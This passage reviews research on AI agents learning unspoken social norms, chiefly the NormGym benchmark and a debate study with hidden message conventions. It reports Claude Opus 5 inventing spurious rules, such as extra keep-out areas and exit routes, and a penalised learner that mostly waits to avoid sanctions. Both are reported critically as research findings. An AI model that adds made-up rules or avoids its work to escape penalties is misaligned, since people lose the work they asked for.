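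The newcomer has 200 steps to learn. At each step it chooses an action and writes down its current guess at the norm, with its confidence. Its final guess then stays fixed for six test episodes. Three take place in the same café with new starting positions and goals, and three in a different place, such as a bank or a library. Li and colleagues set up every test so that the shortest route breaks the norm. The main measure is *joint success*, which requires the newcomer to complete both goals without ever breaking the norm.

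A small example shows how much the newcomer could learn from others. Suppose an orange agent leaves by the bottom door and gets a red X. Leaving aside norms about how and when agents may move, five of the 50 norms would explain the red X. Then a green agent leaves by the same door and nothing happens.

| Norm | Explains the orange agent's sanction | Allows the green agent's exit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may leave by the bottom door | yes | no |
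| Everyone must leave by the left door | yes | no |
| Everyone must leave by the right door | yes | no |
| Orange leaves right, green left, blue by the bottom | yes | no |
| Orange leaves left, green by the bottom, blue right | yes | yes |

The newcomer can identify the norm from one sanction and one compliant move, without breaking it. A newcomer without the list would have to think of the last rule itself, but it could still infer that the door isn't forbidden to everyone.

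### Completing the task without a violation

The table shows joint success in the familiar café, followed by joint success in new places.

| Agent | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% / 69% | 48% / 55% | 67% / 54% | 30% / 24% | 55.3% / 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69% / 44% | 45% / 58% | 21% / 29% | 48% / 36% | 44.0% / 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% / 36% | 0% / 0% | 38% / 15% | 15% / 15% | 24.0% / 16.7% |
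| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the norm | 100% / 100% | 85% / 85% | 92% / 83% | 85% / 88% | 90.7% / 88.7% |

Four smaller open models scored between 0% and 3.3% in the café. They often failed at the task itself, so their scores are weak evidence about norm learning. Claude Opus 5 scored 95.7% on the task alone, so nearly all of its failures were norm violations.

The bottom row shows that GPT-5.6 Sol's main problem was finding out what the norms were. It failed 84 of the 150 café episodes when it had to learn the norm itself, but only 14 when the researchers told it the norm. What the models learned carried over fairly well to new places, where overall scores fell by only three to seven points.

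Li and colleagues report a human score of 88.0%, which counts only the best performance on each norm. They wanted to check that people can solve the tasks, not to measure how well people usually do. Fifty people each attempted two norms from a random selection of 25, so an average of four people tried each norm. If each had an independent 41% chance of succeeding, at least one of the four would succeed 88% of the time. A typical participant could therefore have done worse than Claude Opus 5.

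For comparison, Li and colleagues trained a separate deep Q-learner on each norm for a million steps, 5,000 times as many as the language models had. The better of two versions reached a joint success of 12.7% in the café and 2% elsewhere. The other version's results help explain these low scores. Without penalties for violations or collisions, it learned to complete every task in the café but usually broke the norm. With penalties, its task success fell to 10.7%. It waited on 55% of steps, and in about a fifth of the episodes it only waited. It avoided penalties mainly by not doing the task, like the robot that stopped clearing mugs because one might break.

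### Learning mostly from one's own mistakes

To see what the models learned from, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol score how well each written guess matched the real norm. Human raters agreed with 70% of a sample of these scores and disagreed with 14%. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although the models kept breaking the norm and receiving sanctions.

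The newcomer's guesses improved most after its own violations, less after it saw others sanctioned, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. Human participants mostly reported relying on watching others, or equally on that and their own experience. An agent that learns mainly from its own sanctions has to break the norm to learn it, much like the reinforcement learners, though far fewer times.

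In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must not move within a distance of six from anyone in another group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 such moves without being sanctioned. The model kept this rule until one of its own moves drew a red X. NormGym sanctions every violation, so a single unpunished move disproved the rule. Even if the model assumed that only one violation in 20 drew a sanction, the chance of 173 in a row going unpunished would be 0.95¹⁷³, or about 1 in 7,000.

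The models may neglect other agents partly because of how the program presents evidence to them. According to the paper's appendix, the prompt states in words when the newcomer is sanctioned, while other agents' sanctions appear as marks in the picture. The memory covers the last ten steps and lists everyone's positions, but it records only the newcomer's own sanctions. At about three contrary moves per step, roughly 30 of the 173 would have been in memory at any time, with no note that they had gone unpunished. According to the main text, however, the record includes every agent's sanctions. If the appendix is right, rerunning the test with everyone's sanctions in words would show how much of the neglect comes from the prompt.

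The models also inferred norms that didn't exist. Claude Opus 5 often wrote down four or more rules, and 43% of its rules were spurious, meaning that nothing in the norm or the instructions supported them. For example, it correctly worked out that the queue had to bend to the left, then added a required exit route and several areas to keep out of. These additions resemble the false norms of the newcomer in Oldenburg and Tan's orchard. They probably did Claude Opus 5 little harm in the test, because an agent can obey an unnecessary rule and still succeed if the rule doesn't block its way. In a real workplace, though, colleagues would notice if a robot took long detours around areas anyone may enter.

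### Training on other norms

Practising on some norms might teach a model how to learn others. To test this, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, with separate training for each family. The table compares four exercises.

| Exercise | Accuracy on the exercise, before and after training | Joint success on new norms |
|---|---|---|
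| No training | – | 0% |
| Pick the norm from a list | 16.6% → 47.0% | 3.9% |
| Choose a permitted action | 26.0% → 55.7% | 2.0% |
| Judge whether someone else's move breaks the norm | 53.4% → 79.9% | 0% |
| Choose and judge together | 39.7% → 70.2% | 13.7% |

The model got much better at each exercise, but its performance as a newcomer improved little. Combining the two exercises gave the best result, 13.7%, but this is weak evidence that the combination works best, since it represents seven successes in 51 episodes, compared with two for the runner-up. The trained models still barely changed their guesses after watching others. The new norms came from the same families as the training norms, so an unfamiliar kind of norm would probably be harder. A larger model might benefit more from this training.

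### A debate with an unspoken entry rule

In NormGym the sanction is clear, because a red X appears straight after the violation. Wynn and colleagues tested a vaguer sanction in a community that debates difficult multiple-choice questions. Two agents built on GPT-5 nano enforce a norm about how to write messages, which is hidden from a newcomer built on a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B. The newcomer would answer more questions correctly if it could read their reasoning. When its last message follows the norm, they share their answers with it. Otherwise they write only "No response."

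The 48 norms include starting with "Great question!", using a check mark, and writing the invented word "drendal" instead of "and". Each community debates 50 questions. At first the newcomer only watches, and its chance of taking part rises until it joins every debate.

A newcomer that only kept the last ten debates in its context rarely followed the norm, even when it ran on a version of Claude Sonnet. Wynn and colleagues conclude that memory is not enough and that language models need an explicit framework for reasoning about norms. They tested four such frameworks, which they call *normative modules*, each of which edits the newcomer's message before it is sent.

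| Module | How it works |
|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Rewrites the message to match the other agents' messages, without stating a rule |
| Infer + Edit | States a rule in one or two sentences, then rewrites the message to follow it |
| Contrastive | Compares messages that follow the norm with messages that drew a refusal, then states a rule and checks it |
| Theory of Mind | Estimates what each member believes the norm is, then combines the estimates into one rule |

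The Contrastive module comes closest to learning from judged cases, because a proper answer marks a message as acceptable and "No response." marks it as a violation.

Direct Edit did best on average, with 61% of its messages following the norm. Infer + Edit depended heavily on the model, scoring 63% with Gemma 4 31B, 12% with GPT-5 nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B, probably because a wrong rule at the first stage leads to a wrong edit at the second. In a smaller test with Qwen3 8B, the Theory of Mind module did better than Infer + Edit (20% against 2%), but also estimating what the members thought of the newcomer added only about one percentage point.

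These results only partly support the conclusion that an explicit framework is needed, since the most successful module never states a rule. The modules also had better instructions. The newcomer without a module was told to take part in the debate and to find constructive ways to restart it if others didn't engage, with no mention of a convention. The Theory of Mind module, by contrast, was told that there is a hidden norm and that it should look for small symbols, emoticons or punctuation at the beginning or end of messages. This removes the need to notice that a norm exists and leaves fewer hypotheses to consider. NormGym also reveals that there is a norm, by asking for a guess at every step.

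Asking a model about norms can change its behavior. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, had groups of four language-model agents play a game in which each receives 10 points per round and decides how many to put into a shared pot. In one condition, the researchers privately asked each agent after every round what people typically contribute and what contribution is socially acceptable, then added its answers to its later context. This alone raised average contributions by 0.58 to 1.39 points, depending on the model. The agents were forming a norm together rather than learning an existing one, but the result suggests that a newcomer that has to write down its guesses about a norm may behave differently from one that doesn't.

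Some of the norms in the debates were also hard to follow even for a model that knew them. Messages complied 61% of the time with norms that needed only a small insertion, such as a symbol, but 17% of the time with norms that required a word an exact number of times, and 15% of the time when the norm was to replace "and" with "drendal". These rates reflect both failures to learn a norm and failures to carry it out, which NormGym separates by telling one model the norm. The Contrastive module's editing instructions also require plain text with no special characters, which may explain some of its failures, since many of the norms require a symbol or an emoji.

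### Copying habits along with the norm

Modules that followed the norm more often also copied more of the unenforced quirks that Wynn and colleagues gave some members. In one case, the norm was to include a star symbol, but the Contrastive module's stated rule left this out and instead required every message to contain "velmish", which was only one agent's habit.

Copying everything is sensible when it has no downside, because it makes an accidental violation less likely. The researchers therefore added a downside by limiting messages to 200 words and giving the members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet or listing at least 12 numbered steps. According to earlier research they cite, preschool children copy fewer unnecessary actions when copying has a downside. The language models did not become more selective. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model, both correct answers and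 norm-following fell by more than half, although the instructions had mentioned the word limit.

A newcomer that can take part can separate the norm from the quirks with a simple test. Suppose its messages get answers and contain a star, a triangle, "side" and "velmish". It can leave out one of the four at a time and see whether it still gets answers. If only the star matters, four messages are enough to show it, and only the one without a star breaks the norm. Wynn and colleagues suggest that future systems should determine whether a message would still have drawn a sanction without a given behaviour. None of the four modules plans such a test, and they learn from whatever messages the newcomer has sent.

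### Ignoring others and copying them

In NormGym, models learn almost nothing from what others do, while in the debates they copy others too much. These findings seem to disagree, but Li and colleagues measured whether a model's stated belief became more accurate, while Wynn and colleagues measured what appeared in its messages. A model can easily copy a pattern without using it to rule out a false belief. In both settings, the models make poor use of information about which behaviour draws a sanction.

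Another test in NormGym gave a more favourable result. Li and colleagues took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded every time and gave all the other agents an extra habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time on six of the norms but did worse on the other two, both of which forbade using a door. For one of these, it took the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way. GPT-5.6 Sol was more selective than the models in the debates, but it is also a much stronger model, and the researchers had picked norms that it found easy, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the setting.

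The papers are not independent evidence either. They share two authors, Seokhyun Baek and Gillian Hadfield, and both define norms by their sanctions. Neither tests a norm that people uphold without punishing anyone.

### Language models as a source of candidate rules

The rule-based and Bayesian learners, by contrast, check candidate rules reliably but need someone to propose them. Oldenburg and Tan suggested that a language model could supply the candidates. It could read a description of the café, propose 20 possible norms in words and translate each into a condition that a program can test. NormGym already defines every norm in this form. For example, "nobody may leave by the bottom door" becomes the condition that an agent's next square is not the bottom door. A program could then compare each candidate with every recorded move and sanction. After the first unpunished move, it would have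 rejected the rule about keeping a distance of six.

The Contrastive module does some of this, but it also uses a language model for the checking. The module prompts the model to compare its rule with all the transcripts and look for counterexamples, yet it still produced the rule about "velmish". A program can easily count which messages contain a word, so an explicit checker should clearly help at this step. The results for picking the norm from a list also support using a checker. Even when the right answer was on the list, the small model found it only 47% of the time after training.

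A checker can't help if the language model never proposes the right rule. Language models probably suggest familiar kinds of rules first, and few people would think of a queue that forms a closed loop of seven squares. The model can also mistranslate a rule into code, in which case the program will test the wrong rule. Norms with vague terms, such as "don't stand too close", have no exact translation.

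Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad (2024), in *SONAR*, combine a language model with an explicit norm learner in a different way, in a small humanoid robot that holds casual conversations. The robot's norms are rules with vague terms, which it handles using *fuzzy logic*, where a statement can be true to a degree. A distance of two metres might count as "medium" to a degree of 0.7 and "low" to 0.5. The robot learns by adjusting what such terms mean in a particular society, and the language model writes what it says. In the experiments, people found this robot more enjoyable and trusted it more than one without explicit awareness of norms. Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad also report that in simulations the system learned adequate behaviour from a relatively small amount of data. The study shows that a language model and a norm learner can work together in one robot, but it doesn't test a language model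 as a source of candidate norms.

A language model could also supply the prior that Tan and colleagues lacked. It has been trained on enough text about homes to rate a rule about Casey's things as more likely than a rule about blue things. NormGym's arbitrary norms are designed to remove most of this advantage, so it may underestimate how well language models would learn the norms of an ordinary household, whereas the stories about knocking and queueing overestimate it. The same prior could mislead a robot in a household whose rules are unusual.

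### Brief, but not one-shot

Neither benchmark measures learning from a single instance. In 200 steps, a NormGym newcomer can see up to 2,000 actions by six to ten agents, and even the first 50 steps, when most of the learning happens, can contain 500. The debates run to 50 questions, with several rounds of messages for each. Both settings provide far less experience than the deep Q-learner's million steps, but much more than a single reprimand.

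The results also come from particular models. Li and colleagues did not test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 or Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which all came out in September 2026. The debates mostly used small models, so the copying seen in them may be less common in larger ones. Newer models may well score higher on NormGym, but a higher score alone would not show whether they had started to learn from others or only learned faster from their own violations.
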